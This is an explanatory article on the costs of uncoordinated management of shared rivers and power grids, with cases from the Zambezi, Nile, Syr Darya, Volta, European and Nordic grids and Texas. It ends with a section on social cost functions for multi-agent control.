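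*The cost of non-cooperation in river basin management* (Tilmant, Kinzelbach and Goor, 2011), an earlier conference abstract, explains the method for the Zambezi and the Nile. It compares a model run that gives irrigation priority with one that sends water wherever it produces the most economic value. Water that an upstream farm consumes can't pass through the turbines downstream, so a cubic metre may be worth much more in the river than on the field. The difference between the runs is a lower bound on the cost of non-cooperation, because the method treats money already spent on dams and canals as sunk.

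The cost is highest when water is scarce. On the Zambezi, it can reach $600 million in a dry year and almost disappears in a wet one. Tilmant and colleagues estimated that the cost in an average year is only a few percent of the value of energy production. The later estimate of 10 percent is an average over all years, including the expensive dry ones, which may partly explain why it is higher.

Here the upstream countries would bear much of the loss from cooperation. Zambia would give up two-thirds of its planned irrigation for 12.5 percent more energy, while Angola and Namibia would give up about 40 percent of theirs so that countries downstream could generate more power. *Economic valuation of benefits and costs associated with the coordinated development* (Tilmant, Kinzelbach and colleagues, 2012) similarly concludes that some upstream irrigation schemes would not make economic sense if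 the planned power stations were built. That conclusion is about the basin's total income, which can rise even when farmers in Angola lose planned irrigation, if a power company in Mozambique gains more.

Failing to coordinate reservoirs can cost more in wet years than in dry ones. Jeuland, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *The costs of uncoordinated infrastructure management in multi-reservoir river basins*, studied the Nam Ngum, a tributary of the Mekong in Laos. With moderate flood control, coordination increased the net benefits of irrigation and hydropower by about 3 to 12 percent, or $12 million to $53 million a year. The gain was generally larger when more water was available and when inflow varied more. This pattern likely differs from the Zambezi's because farms and turbines there compete for the water itself, whereas coordinated reservoirs can also gain by timing their releases well,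 especially when there is more water to store.

On the Nile, most of the gain from coordinated planning came from sharing information. *Operational planning of WEF infrastructure* (Verhagen, van der Zaag and Abraham, 2021) simulated water, energy and food production in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt under 1990–2009 conditions. Each country's controller planned its reservoirs, crops, electricity and trade for the next three years and updated the plan every month. Compared with independent planning, sharing river-flow forecasts raised the region's net returns by 9 percent, or $25 billion over the 20 years. Sharing trade information as well raised the gain to 10 percent, and a single regional plan raised it to 15 percent, or about $2 billion a year.

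This benefit from information is far larger than in the Zambezi study. Verhagen and colleagues let farmers choose crops and irrigation according to the water they expect, and Sudan in particular could use its water more effectively when it knew how much would arrive. Ethiopia gained nothing from the flow forecasts because it is upstream. The regional plan also moved farming towards Egypt, which withdrew 30.6 billion cubic metres more over the period, while Sudan withdrew 26.3 billion less. No country's overall returns fell significantly, but Sudanese farmers might still object to the plan.

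Earlier estimates for the Nile that Verhagen and colleagues cite range from $0.5 billion to about $5 billion a year. The highest comes from an economic model that Whittington and colleagues published in 2005. Its cooperative case includes proposed dams and canals that its comparison case leaves out, so much of the $5 billion could come from construction instead of better coordination. Even in that optimistic cooperative case, the basin's total benefit more than doubles but Sudan's falls from $723 million to $513 million a year.

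All these comparisons are between a perfectly selfish operator, which ignores its neighbour's complaints, and a perfectly cooperative one, which shares all its data and accepts losses for the common good. Real operators usually behave somewhere in between, which would make the true cost smaller than the simulated one. But they also make mistakes that an optimizer would avoid, and those can make it larger. The simulations are most useful for showing where a conflict lies and roughly how much the parties could gain by resolving it.

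### Winter power on the Syr Darya

Records from real dams don't depend on those assumptions, but nobody can rerun the same years with a different operator for comparison. The longest-running conflict is over the Toktogul reservoir in Kyrgyzstan, which controls much of the flow of the Syr Darya. Kyrgyzstan needs electricity most in winter, while farmers downstream in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan need water in summer.

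Soviet central planners settled the conflict through an exchange of water and energy. *The Problem of the Water-Energy Nexus in the Aral Sea Basin* (Mubarakshin, 2022) describes how they balanced the interests of the republics with oil and gas against those of the republics with water. The Toktogul reservoir held water back in winter and released about three-quarters of its yearly total in the growing season. In return, the downstream republics supplied Kyrgyzstan with energy for the winter.

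The exchange broke down after the republics became independent in 1991. When too little fuel arrived, Kyrgyzstan released more water in winter to generate its own electricity, and the summer share of releases fell below half. Downstream areas had floods in winter and water shortages in summer. In Kazakhstan, cotton yields fell by as much as 30 percent on 15,000 hectares.

One estimate is that the winter releases cost Uzbekistan about $1 billion in 2001 alone. That would have been almost a tenth of the country's economic output, so the figure is hard to believe without a detailed breakdown. Farms across the region had also lost Soviet supplies of fertilizer and machinery, and the effect of that loss has to be separated out before a fall in the harvest can be blamed on Toktogul.

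Kyrgyzstan also pays about $25 million a year to maintain the dams and related works, which the Soviet Union built mainly to irrigate land downstream. Winter releases impose a cost on the downstream countries compared with the Soviet schedule, but following that schedule without fuel deliveries imposes a cost on Kyrgyzstan compared with letting it use its own dam freely.

A much larger figure is often cited for the region. *Water Peace at Home Water Peace in the World* puts the cost of limited water cooperation in Central Asia at more than $4.5 billion a year, counting only some of the losses. According to SEI, a research institute based in Stockholm, this total consists of farm losses, inefficient electricity trade and lack of access to finance. It covers five countries and many problems besides Toktogul, so it is not an estimate of what one dam's winter releases cost.

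In 1998 Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan agreed to revive the exchange of water for energy. A later draft agreement also included Tajikistan, the basin's fourth country. *Calculating the Benefits of Transboundary River Basin Cooperation* (2011) used a river model and game theory to compare the draft agreement with independent action and found that every country would gain if all four took part.

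The countries may not need a full agreement on water. *Benefits of Cooperation in Transnational Water-Energy Systems* (2019) simulated a semiarid basin with the same conflict, using data from the Aral Sea region, where the Syr Darya ends. It used the water value method, which compares the benefit of releasing a unit of water now with the expected benefit of storing it for later. The study tested several combinations of national priorities and regional energy trade. Cooperation on power alone came closest to the result of full cooperation on water and power, and it cost the countries less than acting independently.

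This makes sense for Toktogul, because Kyrgyzstan can keep more water for the summer if it can buy enough winter electricity from its neighbours. A new dam upstream could also help by generating power in winter and letting Toktogul store the water it releases. Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan plan to build such a dam together, called Kambarata-1. The discussion paper *Water-Energy Coordination in the Syr Darya River Basin Countries* presents it as a possible model of cooperation between states.

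### Floods on the Volta

Floods are a source of conflict in West Africa's Volta basin. Bagre Dam in Burkina Faso produces power and supplies irrigation, but it spills more than 80 percent of its yearly inflow during the August and September peak. *Quantifying Cooperation Benefits for New Dams in Transboundary Water Systems* (Gonzalez, Matrosov and colleagues, 2021) reports that these spills contribute to floods in northern Ghana, which have killed more than 63 people and displaced over 100,000. Burkina Faso has agreed to give two weeks' notice before spilling.

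The dam did not cause all this damage. Intense rain also causes floods in northern Ghana, and without Bagre the river would have carried most of that water downstream anyway. The dam's operators can fairly be held responsible only for the damage that a different release schedule would have prevented.

Gonzalez and colleagues partly answer this by using past flows and water levels to infer the rules that Bagre's operators have followed, rather than assuming that the operators are perfectly selfish. They then compare those rules with cooperative operation of the existing dams and Pwalugu, a dam planned downstream in Ghana. With cooperation, both countries could produce more energy, but some of the benefits people get from the river's ecosystems would decline. Communities below Pwalugu rely on the yearly flood for crops, fishing ponds and grazing, so a plan that is good for both governments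 could still leave those communities worse off.

In 2023, water released from Ghana's own Akosombo Dam, much further downstream, flooded towns along the lower river and displaced more than 25,000 people. Heavy inflows had brought the dam's reservoir, Lake Volta, close to its maximum level, and the Volta River Authority, the state power company, began spilling water in September and continued into October. The authority said it had to protect the dam, but critics argued that it should have started earlier and released the water more gradually.

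A power company has a reason to keep a reservoir high, because each cubic metre of water produces more electricity when it falls further, and water that goes over a spillway produces none. But a high reservoir has less room to hold floodwater. This incentive doesn't prove that the authority delayed the release to protect its revenue. To find out how much of the flood was avoidable, an investigator would have to simulate an earlier release using only the forecasts the operators had at the time.

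### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

Ethiopia's new dam on the Blue Nile can store far more water for later release. It stands about 15 kilometres upstream of the Sudanese border, and its reservoir can hold 74 billion cubic metres, about one and a half times the river's average yearly flow there. Ethiopia built the dam to generate electricity, but in a drought, how much water it releases could matter a great deal to Sudan and Egypt.

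Simulations suggest that the dam could help all three countries if they cooperated. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which joint management increased the basin's total benefits and gave Sudan and Egypt a more secure water supply in dry years. A large reservoir can store water in a wet year for use in a dry one, if the operator is willing to release it then.

Yang and Block, in *Water sharing policies conditioned on hydrologic variability to inform reservoir operations*, propose a rule for doing this. They first search for operating policies that produce as much electricity as possible while keeping yearly releases steady. From the best of these, they derive a minimum release that depends on the year's inflow and never exceeds the historical average of about 49 billion cubic metres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule requires 24.5 billion cubic metres plus half the inflow.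 In a year with an inflow of 30 billion, the dam would have to release 39.5 billion, drawing 9.5 billion from storage. Ethiopia would enter the next year with less water for power, and Sudan and Egypt would avoid about half the shortage.

Yang and Block report that a rule of this type can balance power and downstream supply, especially in dry conditions. They use the steadiness of yearly releases as a substitute for modeling what farms and cities in Sudan and Egypt need. That measure does not penalize a release that comes in the wrong month. Sudan would be more exposed to bad timing than Egypt because it has much less storage. Egypt's High Aswan Dam can hold more than a year of the Nile's flow.

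The three governments disagree about how binding any rule should be. Ethiopia has resisted permanent commitments to release fixed amounts of water. It says it has a right to develop its own river and that a hydropower dam takes no water from its neighbours. Egypt, which gets nearly all its fresh water from the Nile, wants a legally binding agreement on the dam's operation, above all during droughts. It claims 55.5 billion cubic metres a year under a 1959 treaty with Sudan, which Ethiopia was not party to and rejects. Sudan could benefit from steadier flows, but it also wants a binding agreement and regular data because its Roseires Dam is a short distance downstream.

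Ethiopia began to fill the reservoir in 2020 and inaugurated the dam on September 9, 2025, without such an agreement. Within weeks, floods hit parts of Sudan and later low-lying land in Egypt. Egypt accused Ethiopia of holding back too much water during the rains and then releasing it abruptly. Ethiopia rejected this and said the dam had made the flood smaller.

Both governments could be partly right, because a dam can lower the year's highest flow and still cause a second rise later, when people downstream no longer expect one. A fair test would compare the daily releases with the flow that would have reached Sudan without the dam, and with what a coordinated schedule could have achieved. Ethiopia's operators have the most direct records for that comparison.

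In January 2026, US President Donald Trump offered to restart mediation between Egypt and Ethiopia, and Egypt's president welcomed the offer. By December 2026, the completed dam had operated for only about 15 months, which is too short to include the multi-year drought that Egypt fears most.

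## How do costs move between areas of a power grid?

Unlike water released from a dam, which flows downhill to users who are usually easy to identify, power takes every available path between a plant and its customers. Some of those paths may belong to operators who have nothing to do with the sale. Much of the evidence on the resulting costs comes from real markets, where conventional software determines the flows and people set many of its limits. Research on fair curtailment and fair repair after storms relies mostly on small test networks.

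### Loop flow

Suppose identical lines connect three areas, A, B and C, in a triangle, and a plant in A sells 300 megawatts to customers in B. The contract involves only A and B, but the power splits between the direct line and the route through C. That route is twice as long, so it impedes the flow twice as much and carries half as much power. The direct line carries 200 megawatts, and the other two lines carry 100 each.

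If C has a different operator, its lines carry power from a trade between A and B that it has no part in. This is called loop flow. It uses capacity that C might need for its own customers, and the contract between A and B doesn't compensate C for it. For example, trades between northern and southern Germany have long sent power through Poland and the Czech Republic, and both countries installed special transformers near the German border to limit these flows. According to the *Cross Zonal Electricity Trade 2025 Infographic* (2025) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, trading inside other countries' price zones sometimes makes congestion worse in this way.

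### How one full line changes everyone's price

A locational price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a particular place without overloading any line. Montel's *Flow based market coupling intro webinar* distinguishes nodal pricing, in which each connection point has its own price, from zonal pricing, in which a whole area shares one price. PJM uses nodal prices and Europe uses zonal prices.

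Suppose power from the plant in A costs $20 per megawatt-hour and power from a plant in B costs $60. Customers in B still need 300 megawatts, but the line between A and C can carry only 80.

| | No line full | A–C line limited to 80 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the plant in A | 300 MW | 240 MW |
| Output of the plant in B | 0 MW | 60 MW |
| Price in A | $20 | $20 |
| Price in B | $20 | $60 |
| Price in C | $20 | $100 |

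A third of the power A sells to B travels through C, so the limit caps A's sales at 240 megawatts and the plant in B has to supply the rest. C has no part in the trade but ends up with the highest price. Neither A nor B alone can supply one more megawatt to a customer in C, because either would push more power onto the full line. To keep the flow on that line constant, B has to generate 2 more megawatts while A generates 1 less, which costs 2 × 60 − 20 = $100, even though no plant on this grid costs more than $60.

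One more megawatt of capacity on the A–C line would let A supply 3 megawatts that now come from B, saving $120 an hour. Economists call this saving the line's shadow price. When only one line is full, the price difference between two places is that line's shadow price multiplied by the share of a trade between them that flows over it. The A–C line carries a third of the power in a trade from A to B and two-thirds in a trade from A to C, so the price differences are $40 and $80.

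Customers in B pay $18,000 an hour, but the two plants receive $8,400. The remaining $9,600 is called congestion income, and in Europe it goes to the grid operators.

*Equilibria in Network Constrained Markets with System Operator* (2025) proves more generally that, when the operator maximizes welfare, prices at the two ends of a link can differ only if the link affects the flow on some full line, which may be elsewhere in the grid. Bagherpour, in *Flow-Based Market Coupling*, gives an example from the first hour of 16 November 2024, when power cost about €19 in western Denmark and €103 in the Netherlands. The cable between them had spare capacity. The bottleneck was a line inside Denmark with a shadow price of about €500, and each megawatt that Danish plants sent to the cable added about 0.17 megawatts to the flow on that line. Multiplying the shadow price by 0.17 gives the price difference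 of about €84.

### Moving a bottleneck to the border

When a large zone has a single price, the market doesn't account for bottlenecks inside the zone, so the grid operator may have to manage them. It can pay plants on both sides of a bottleneck to change their output, which is called countertrading, and its own network customers bear the cost. Alternatively, it can reduce the capacity available for trade with neighbouring zones. This is cheaper for the operator and can keep prices low at home if the zone has cheap power to export.

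Sweden had one price zone until 2011. In 2007, its two northern areas had 43 percent of the generating capacity and 21 percent of the demand, so a lot of power had to travel south through a few crowded lines. The European Commission's *Swedish Interconnectors* (2010) describes how Svenska kraftnät, the state-owned grid operator, cut exports when it expected these lines to fill up. Between 2005 and 2008, it did so in 26 to 34 percent of hours on four links to Denmark, Germany, Poland and southern Norway. In most years, the average cut was more than half the link's capacity.

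In the hours when these cuts caused or worsened congestion on the link, power in eastern Denmark cost about €36 per megawatt-hour more than in Sweden in 2006 and €21 more in 2007. Some of that gap would have existed anyway, because Denmark relied more on expensive thermal plants. An association of Danish energy companies had complained that Svenska kraftnät was trying to save money on countertrading and lower Swedish prices. The Commission took the preliminary view that the practice discriminated against foreign customers, but closed the case without finding a violation.

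In return, Svenska kraftnät committed to divide the country into price zones by 1 November 2011, as Nord Pool Spot (2010) announced. It would then stop cutting exports to relieve internal bottlenecks, except on one stretch along the west coast, where it promised to build a new line. Customers in southern Sweden objected that their prices would rise. The Commission agreed that prices there would probably rise, but called this a necessary result of ending the discrimination. By one estimate, Swedish prices afterwards rose by at most 4 percent and net exports to Finland grew by 5 to 14 percent.

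Until the zones were ready, the operator had to use Swedish plants to relieve part of the congestion before it cut exports. Sadowska and Willems, in *Market Integration and Economic Efficiency at Conflict*, examine how this kind of remedy can conflict with keeping total costs low. A rule that favours domestic measures protects foreign customers, but it can raise total costs in hours when a small cut in exports would have been the cheapest way to relieve the line.

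TenneT, a grid operator in Germany, had a similar problem with wind power. According to the European Commission's *DE/DK Interconnector* (2018), TenneT normally allowed no imports from western Denmark when German wind output exceeded 3,000 megawatts. In the first half of 2016, only 13 percent of the 1,582 megawatts that regulators thought the link could safely carry was available to the market. TenneT argued that more imports could endanger an already congested network. The Commission replied that TenneT could use countertrading instead, and that the expense did not justify limiting imports.

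Different groups lost out this time: producers in Denmark and other Nordic countries missed sales, and customers in Germany, Austria and Luxembourg may have paid more because expensive German plants ran in place of cheaper Danish ones. TenneT's limits benefited its own network and the German producers who already had access to it, and kept its countertrading costs down, but they did not clearly benefit German electricity users.

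TenneT disputed the preliminary findings but agreed to guarantee at least 1,300 megawatts of import capacity in every hour, with narrow exceptions for failures and emergencies. The guarantee lasts nine years and rises as new lines open. Again, the Commission did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. TenneT was to meet the guarantee mainly by countertrading with Denmark. The market may schedule an export from Denmark that TenneT then pays to cancel in part, which protects access to the market without moving much more power.

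### The 70 percent rule and its cost

The EU turned the principle behind these cases into a general rule in 2019. Grid operators had until the end of 2025 to make at least 70 percent of the capacity of every relevant line available for trade between zones. The rest is for loop flows, power flows inside the zone and a safety margin.

ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025) found that in 2024, operators in 13 central EU countries offered an average of 54 percent of the capacity of their most congested lines for trade between zones, short of the EU's 70 percent minimum. Full compliance in these countries would have produced an estimated €580 million in gains from trade that year, but they achieved only 40 percent of that, losing almost €350 million. Full compliance might also have avoided 147 severe price spikes in south-eastern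 Europe in the summer of 2024. ACER also estimated that the rule would have lowered peak prices in central and south-eastern zones by up to €78 per megawatt-hour on average, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

These gains are modelled estimates, but making the capacity available costs operators money. EU operators spent €4.3 billion in 2024 on countertrading and similar measures to manage all kinds of congestion. An operator that offers more capacity to its neighbours may have to spend more on these measures, and its own customers usually pay. According to Global Transmission's *European power grid report ACER flags bottlenecks and integration needs*, central Europe still lacks a regional system for sharing such costs.

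PJM and its western neighbour, MISO, have had an agreement to share the cost of relieving congested lines since 2005. Each operator is entitled to a certain amount of capacity on the other's lines, based largely on flows in 2004. When a line that both affect reaches its limit, they compare their costs of reducing the flow, and the one that can do it more cheaply makes more of the adjustment. Afterwards, an operator that used more than its entitlement pays the other for the excess at the line's shadow price, while an operator that used less in order to help receives a payment.

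In the triangle, suppose the full line belongs to C's operator, and a single neighbour runs both A and B and is entitled to 50 of the 80 megawatts. For the other 30, the neighbour would owe C's operator 30 × $120 = $3,600 an hour. This is much like the Pigouvian charge for river water, with a free allowance. The allowance determines who pays, but the neighbour has a reason to reduce its flow either way. An entitlement based on 2004 flows favours whoever was using the lines then, even if the plants and customers have since changed.

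### A common objective for the Nordic grid

In October 2024, the Nordic countries changed how they share their power lines. Until then, operators announced a fixed capacity for each border every day before trading began. Under the new method, flow-based market coupling, operators instead state how much capacity is available on each important line and how much of each area's exports would travel over it. Market Coupling Steering Committee's *Flow-Based Methodology Successfully Implemented in the Nordic Region* (2024) gives 29 October as the first trading day under the new method for Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

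Software then matches bids from buyers and sellers. According to *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market* (2026), the algorithm, which the rest of Europe also uses, maximizes social welfare within these line limits. Social welfare here is the total gain of buyers and sellers plus congestion income, with each euro counted equally regardless of who receives it.

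The new flow-based method can use the same wires more fully. Svenska kraftnät's *Webbinarium om flödesbaserad marknadskoppling* (2020) uses a triangle in which A and B produce power, C consumes it, and each line can carry 1,000 megawatts. If the operator has to set fixed limits in advance, it can safely let A and B export 1,000 megawatts each. But when A has plenty of wind and B has none, A could send 1,500 megawatts without overloading any line, because only two-thirds of it would take the direct line to C. The flow-based method would allow the extra 500 megawatts, which the fixed limit would block.

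The method also produces flows that look like mistakes, with power moving from an area with a high price to one with a low price. *Maaliskuu 2023 Flow-based rinnakkaisajot* (2023), from Finland's grid operator Fingrid, calls these flows non-intuitive. One appears in the price table above, where power flows from C, at $100, to B, at $60. Running a more expensive plant in C and sending its power to B can even lower the total cost. Suppose C has a small plant that costs $80 per megawatt. Each megawatt it produces relieves the full line enough for A to add another megawatt. Together these cost $100 and replace 2 megawatts from B that would cost $120.

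In the spring of 2026, according to Bagherpour, a line in central Norway limited the flow of power from the north. Reservoirs in the north were very full, but the software held back production there because northern Norwegian production put twice as much load on the line as production in northern Sweden. Central Norway had little water in its reservoirs but had to produce more, because most of its plants were on the other side of the bottleneck. Prices were very low in the north and high in the centre. Strong winds could make power in central Norway more expensive, because a group of wind farms north of the bottleneck then used up the line's remaining capacity.

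This outcome can be good for the Nordic region as a whole and still be bad for a household in central Norway or a power company in the north. Neither receives a share of the gain through the market.

Before the switch, the operators simulated the new method alongside the old one. In Fingrid's results for March 2023, the Nordic countries gained overall, but some areas lost money. The two northern Swedish zones gained €41 million and €17 million, while the zone that includes Stockholm lost about €18 million. Finland lost €2.3 million because of lower congestion income. Fingrid noted modelling errors in the simulations, so the figures may be unreliable, especially the smaller ones.

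Each of these totals combines the effects on producers, consumers and grid operators, which hides transfers between them within a zone. Northern Sweden has more hydropower than it needs. When more of that power can reach the south, northern prices tend to rise, so northern power companies gain while households and factories there pay more. Jorgensen, of the Danish operator Energinet, reports that the simulated effects for July 2023 to June 2024 differed greatly between zones. Exports to the rest of Europe rose by 3 percent.

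Real flows did increase. Bagherpour found that in the first year, average flows across the main northern and central sections of the Nordic grid were 32 and 31 percent higher than in the two years before, but only 0.2 percent higher across the southern section. *Erfarenheter av första tiden med flödesbaserad metod* (Bergman, 2025) reports record flows from north to south in Sweden, but also more hours in which prices differed between its two northern zones. *Nordic market coupling* (Mollestad, 2024) also describes higher prices in some areas within a month of the launch.

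The new method probably caused some of the increase in flows, but it is hard to say how much. *Kraftmarkedsåret 2025*, from the Norwegian grid operator Statnett, notes that a stronger line between central and southern Norway and a move to 15-minute trading came in the same period. Bergman also mentions good water levels. The day-ahead gain is also only part of the result. Energiforsk's *Impact of flow based on the intraday market* (2023) warned that lower capacity for later trading on some borders could leave larger imbalances to fix in real time.

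Between 5 and 6 p.m. on 6 November 2024, the price in western Denmark reached €550 per megawatt-hour, the highest in the Nordic region that month. *Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation* (2025) finds that the two most restrictive transmission limits that hour were inside Sweden, with shadow prices of €1,513 and €1,019 per megawatt. Danish customers can therefore still pay for Swedish bottlenecks, but trades between Swedish zones now compete with exports for the same lines. Previously, the operator cut the exports in advance.

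National operators still supply the line limits, and how they calculate them affects prices even though they all share one objective. Statnett relies much more than the other Nordic operators on emergency adjustments to increase line capacity. Calculating the limits also requires an assumption about which plants will respond when the market shifts a zone's production. For central and northern Norway, Statnett based this assumption on forecasts until 1 June 2026, when it switched to each plant's installed capacity. It expects the switch to make the limits more predictable, but the switch can also move money between zones without any change in the grid or the objective. Outsiders can check such assumptions only if operators disclose them.

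### Who loses power in a shortage

High prices can't solve a severe shortage fast enough, so an operator has to order cuts, and someone has to choose who loses power. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas shut down power plants and gas supplies while demand for heating rose. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and local utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. They generally spared circuits with hospitals and other critical sites, so ordinary homes on those circuits also kept their power. The utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but the cuts were so deep that many had few other circuits left to rotate them through, and some customers went without power for days.

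Researchers compared satellite images of Texas at night in an analysis that the Rockefeller Foundation published in 2021. They found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to go dark as predominantly white areas. Another study, of Harris County, which includes Houston, used phone activity data and also found larger and longer outages in low-income and minority areas.

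This evidence comes from a real grid, but both methods infer outages indirectly. Clouds and snow affect satellite images, and phone activity also drops when people leave home. Neither study shows that a utility chose circuits because of who lived there. Unequal outages could arise without such intent, because a rule that sheds the required number of megawatts and protects critical sites takes no account of how long a neighbourhood has been without heat. The location of hospitals can therefore affect who goes without heat.

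### Sharing cuts to solar power

Operators cut supply as well as demand. When many homes on a street export solar power at noon, the voltage rises, and the grid operator may have to limit their exports, which is called curtailment. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on sharing these cuts. Homes at the far end of a line face more curtailment because their exports raise the voltage most, so limiting those exports is the most efficient fix.

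An invented example shows the trade-off between maximizing total exports and treating homes equally. Three homes could each export 6 kilowatts. Each kilowatt raises the voltage at the end of the line by 0.1 volts if it comes from the nearest home, 0.2 from the middle one and 0.3 from the farthest. Full exports would raise the voltage by 3.6 volts, but the limit is 2.4. The efficient solution cuts only the farthest home, from 6 kilowatts to 2, leaving 14 kilowatts in total. If all three homes must export the same amount, each can export only 4 kilowatts, for a total of 12.

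de Carvalho and colleagues define the price of fairness as (U − F)/U, where U is the total benefit of the efficient solution and F is the total benefit of the fair one. Here it is (14 − 12)/14, or 14 percent. But the homes could also keep the efficient solution and divide the income equally. Each would then earn as much as from exporting 4.7 kilowatts, which is better for all three than equal cuts. In this case, fairness costs anything only if the operator can't transfer money between customers.

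Equal exports are also only one definition of fairness. Other schemes in the review aim for equal cuts, cuts in proportion to each home's available solar output, or equal net financial benefit. Some change the network's layout from day to day so that the same homes aren't always disadvantaged. According to de Carvalho and colleagues, few of the studies clearly report how much efficiency is lost under their scheme, which makes it hard to compare schemes or predict the loss for a real utility.

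### Restoring power after a disaster

After a storm, utilities usually repair the main lines first and then the places where a repair restores the most demand. Small or isolated communities can wait a long time. In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) simulated alternatives over 24 hours on a standard test network with 33 connection points. In their model, an operator assigns repair crews to damaged lines and divides the available power from the main grid, local generators, and solar panels with batteries.

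The study compared three objectives. The first minimizes the total cost of restoration. The second gives extra weight to places where a small share of demand is met, and a parameter α sets how strong this preference is. The third protects the most vulnerable communities by weighting each place's shortfall by a vulnerability score and minimizing the largest weighted shortfall. It also guarantees every place a certain fraction of the service it would get under the second objective, and the operator can cap the extra cost.

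Stronger fairness sometimes reduced efficiency less than moderate fairness did, because α applies to the share of each place's demand that is met, while efficiency depends on the amount of electricity delivered. In an invented example, a town needs 100 units of power and gets 20, while two villages need 10 each and get 5. A crew has time for one repair, which can either raise the town's supply to 60 or give both villages everything they need.

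| | Repair the town's line | Repair the villages' line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand met in the town | 60% | 20% |
| Share of demand met in each village | 50% | 100% |
| Total power delivered | 70 | 40 |

Supplying the town is the most efficient choice. With α = 1, the objective is to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the three shares, and supplying the villages scores better (−1.61 against −1.90). This gives up 30 of 70 units, so the price of fairness is 43 percent. With α = 2, the objective is to minimize the sum of 1 divided by each share, which puts more emphasis on the worst-served place. Supplying the town then scores better (5.67 against 7), so the price of fairness is zero. A designer who assumes that a lower α always means a lower price of fairness could therefore choose the worst setting.

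On the test network, Mao and colleagues also found plans for vulnerable communities that met both fairness standards at a lower cost than the plan based on α alone. Improving service for an isolated area required an earlier repair, because the area could not receive power until it was reconnected. For areas that were already connected, the operator could improve service just by dividing the power differently. The vulnerability scores were only illustrative, and the model assumes that the operator knows all the damage at the start.

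In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems*, Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026) drop that last assumption. In their simulations on a modified 69-point test network, new failures occur at random while crews are working. The method uses the utility's records of past failures to divide the territory so that each crew can expect the same share of future ones. Each crew then updates its route as new failures appear. They report that this restores power quickly and fairly.

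Equal workloads don't guarantee equal waits, however. A rural crew with the same number of expected failures as a city crew has to drive farther between them, so its customers may still be the last to get power back. A utility considering the method could check this by comparing each area's waiting times in past storms with those the method would have produced.

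## How can several users' interests be combined in one objective?

A controller that serves several users still needs one number to minimize. The designer therefore chooses a social cost function, a formula that combines all users' costs into that number. The simplest one adds the costs up. The choice of function can determine who gets the water or the power even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the storm-repair example, changing one parameter sent the crew to the villages instead of the town.

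In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) argue that the right formula depends on how far the designer can compare different users' costs. A dam operator may know what a cut in water supply would cost each of two farms in dollars, or only which farm would suffer more, or neither. Each case supports a different formula. The argument is mathematical and comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

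### What any formula should respect

Shilov and colleagues start with a few axioms, or basic requirements. One is the Pareto principle, which requires the formula to prefer one outcome to another if every user is better off under the first. Some popular measures of inequality violate this principle. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give an example in which one decision costs two users 1 and 2, and another costs them 3 each. A controller that minimized the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, would choose the second decision because its costs are equal, even though both users would be worse off.

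Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on what those two outcomes cost the users. Designers can easily break this rule by accident. To put unlike costs on one scale, they may divide each user's cost by the range of costs that user could face. Suppose release plan X costs two users 2 and 4, plan Y costs them 4 and 2, and plan Z costs them 3 and 3. After the division, X and Y tie. If Z's costs change to 1 and 8, X beats Y, although the costs of X and Y have not changed. Someone who can influence the list of options could use this to change the decision.

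Continuity requires that a tiny change in costs doesn't reverse a clear ranking. This matters for a controller because its measurements of flow and demand are never exact. Many designers also want anonymity, which means that swapping two users' costs leaves the ranking the same. Anonymity would be wrong for a river where some farms have larger legal water rights than others.

If a ranking meets the first three requirements, a theorem guarantees that a formula based only on the users' costs can reproduce it. Other facts, such as who caused the shortage or who used the water first, affect the ranking only if the designer includes them in a user's cost or weight.

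### Four levels of comparability

In the table, Lⱼ is the cost to user j, L̄ is the average cost, and Lⱼ⁰ is user j's cost in a baseline situation, such as having no water. The designer chooses the weights wⱼ and γ.

| What the designer can compare | Formula to minimize |
|---|---|
| Which user is worse off, but not by how much | The largest cost, max Lⱼ |
| Changes in each user's own cost, but nothing between users | The negative of the Nash product, −∏(Lⱼ⁰ − Lⱼ)^wⱼ |
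| Changes in cost between users, but not their total costs | The weighted sum, Σ wⱼLⱼ |
| Both changes and total costs between users | The average plus a term for inequality, such as L̄ + γ(max Lⱼ − L̄) |

The worst-off rule, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, minimizes the largest cost. It needs slightly more than the table suggests because, as Hall and colleagues note, a designer who knows only how the users rank from best-off to worst-off could also minimize the cost of the median user, or even of the best-off one. To rule these out, the designer must also assume that a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one never makes the outcome worse, as long as it doesn't reverse their order.

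The Nash product multiplies the users' gains over the baseline. If the designer measures one user's gains in cents instead of dollars, the product becomes 100 times larger for every outcome, so the ranking stays the same. The formula therefore works when nobody can compare the users' scales. But it does not fully satisfy the independence axiom, because the baseline affects the ranking of every other pair of outcomes. Without a baseline, the only formulas that satisfy the axioms are dictatorships, which copy the ranking of a single user.

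The weighted sum requires the designer to know how much a loss to one user matters relative to a loss to another. It ignores differences in users' starting points, such as wealth. With full comparability, the designer can also penalize inequality. In the version shown, γ = 0 gives the plain average and γ = 1 gives the worst-off rule.

### The same water under different rules

Suppose a controller has 100 units of water to divide. User A values each unit at 3 and user B values each at 1.

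| | Water for A | Water for B | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Nash product, equal exponents | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Worst-off rule | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

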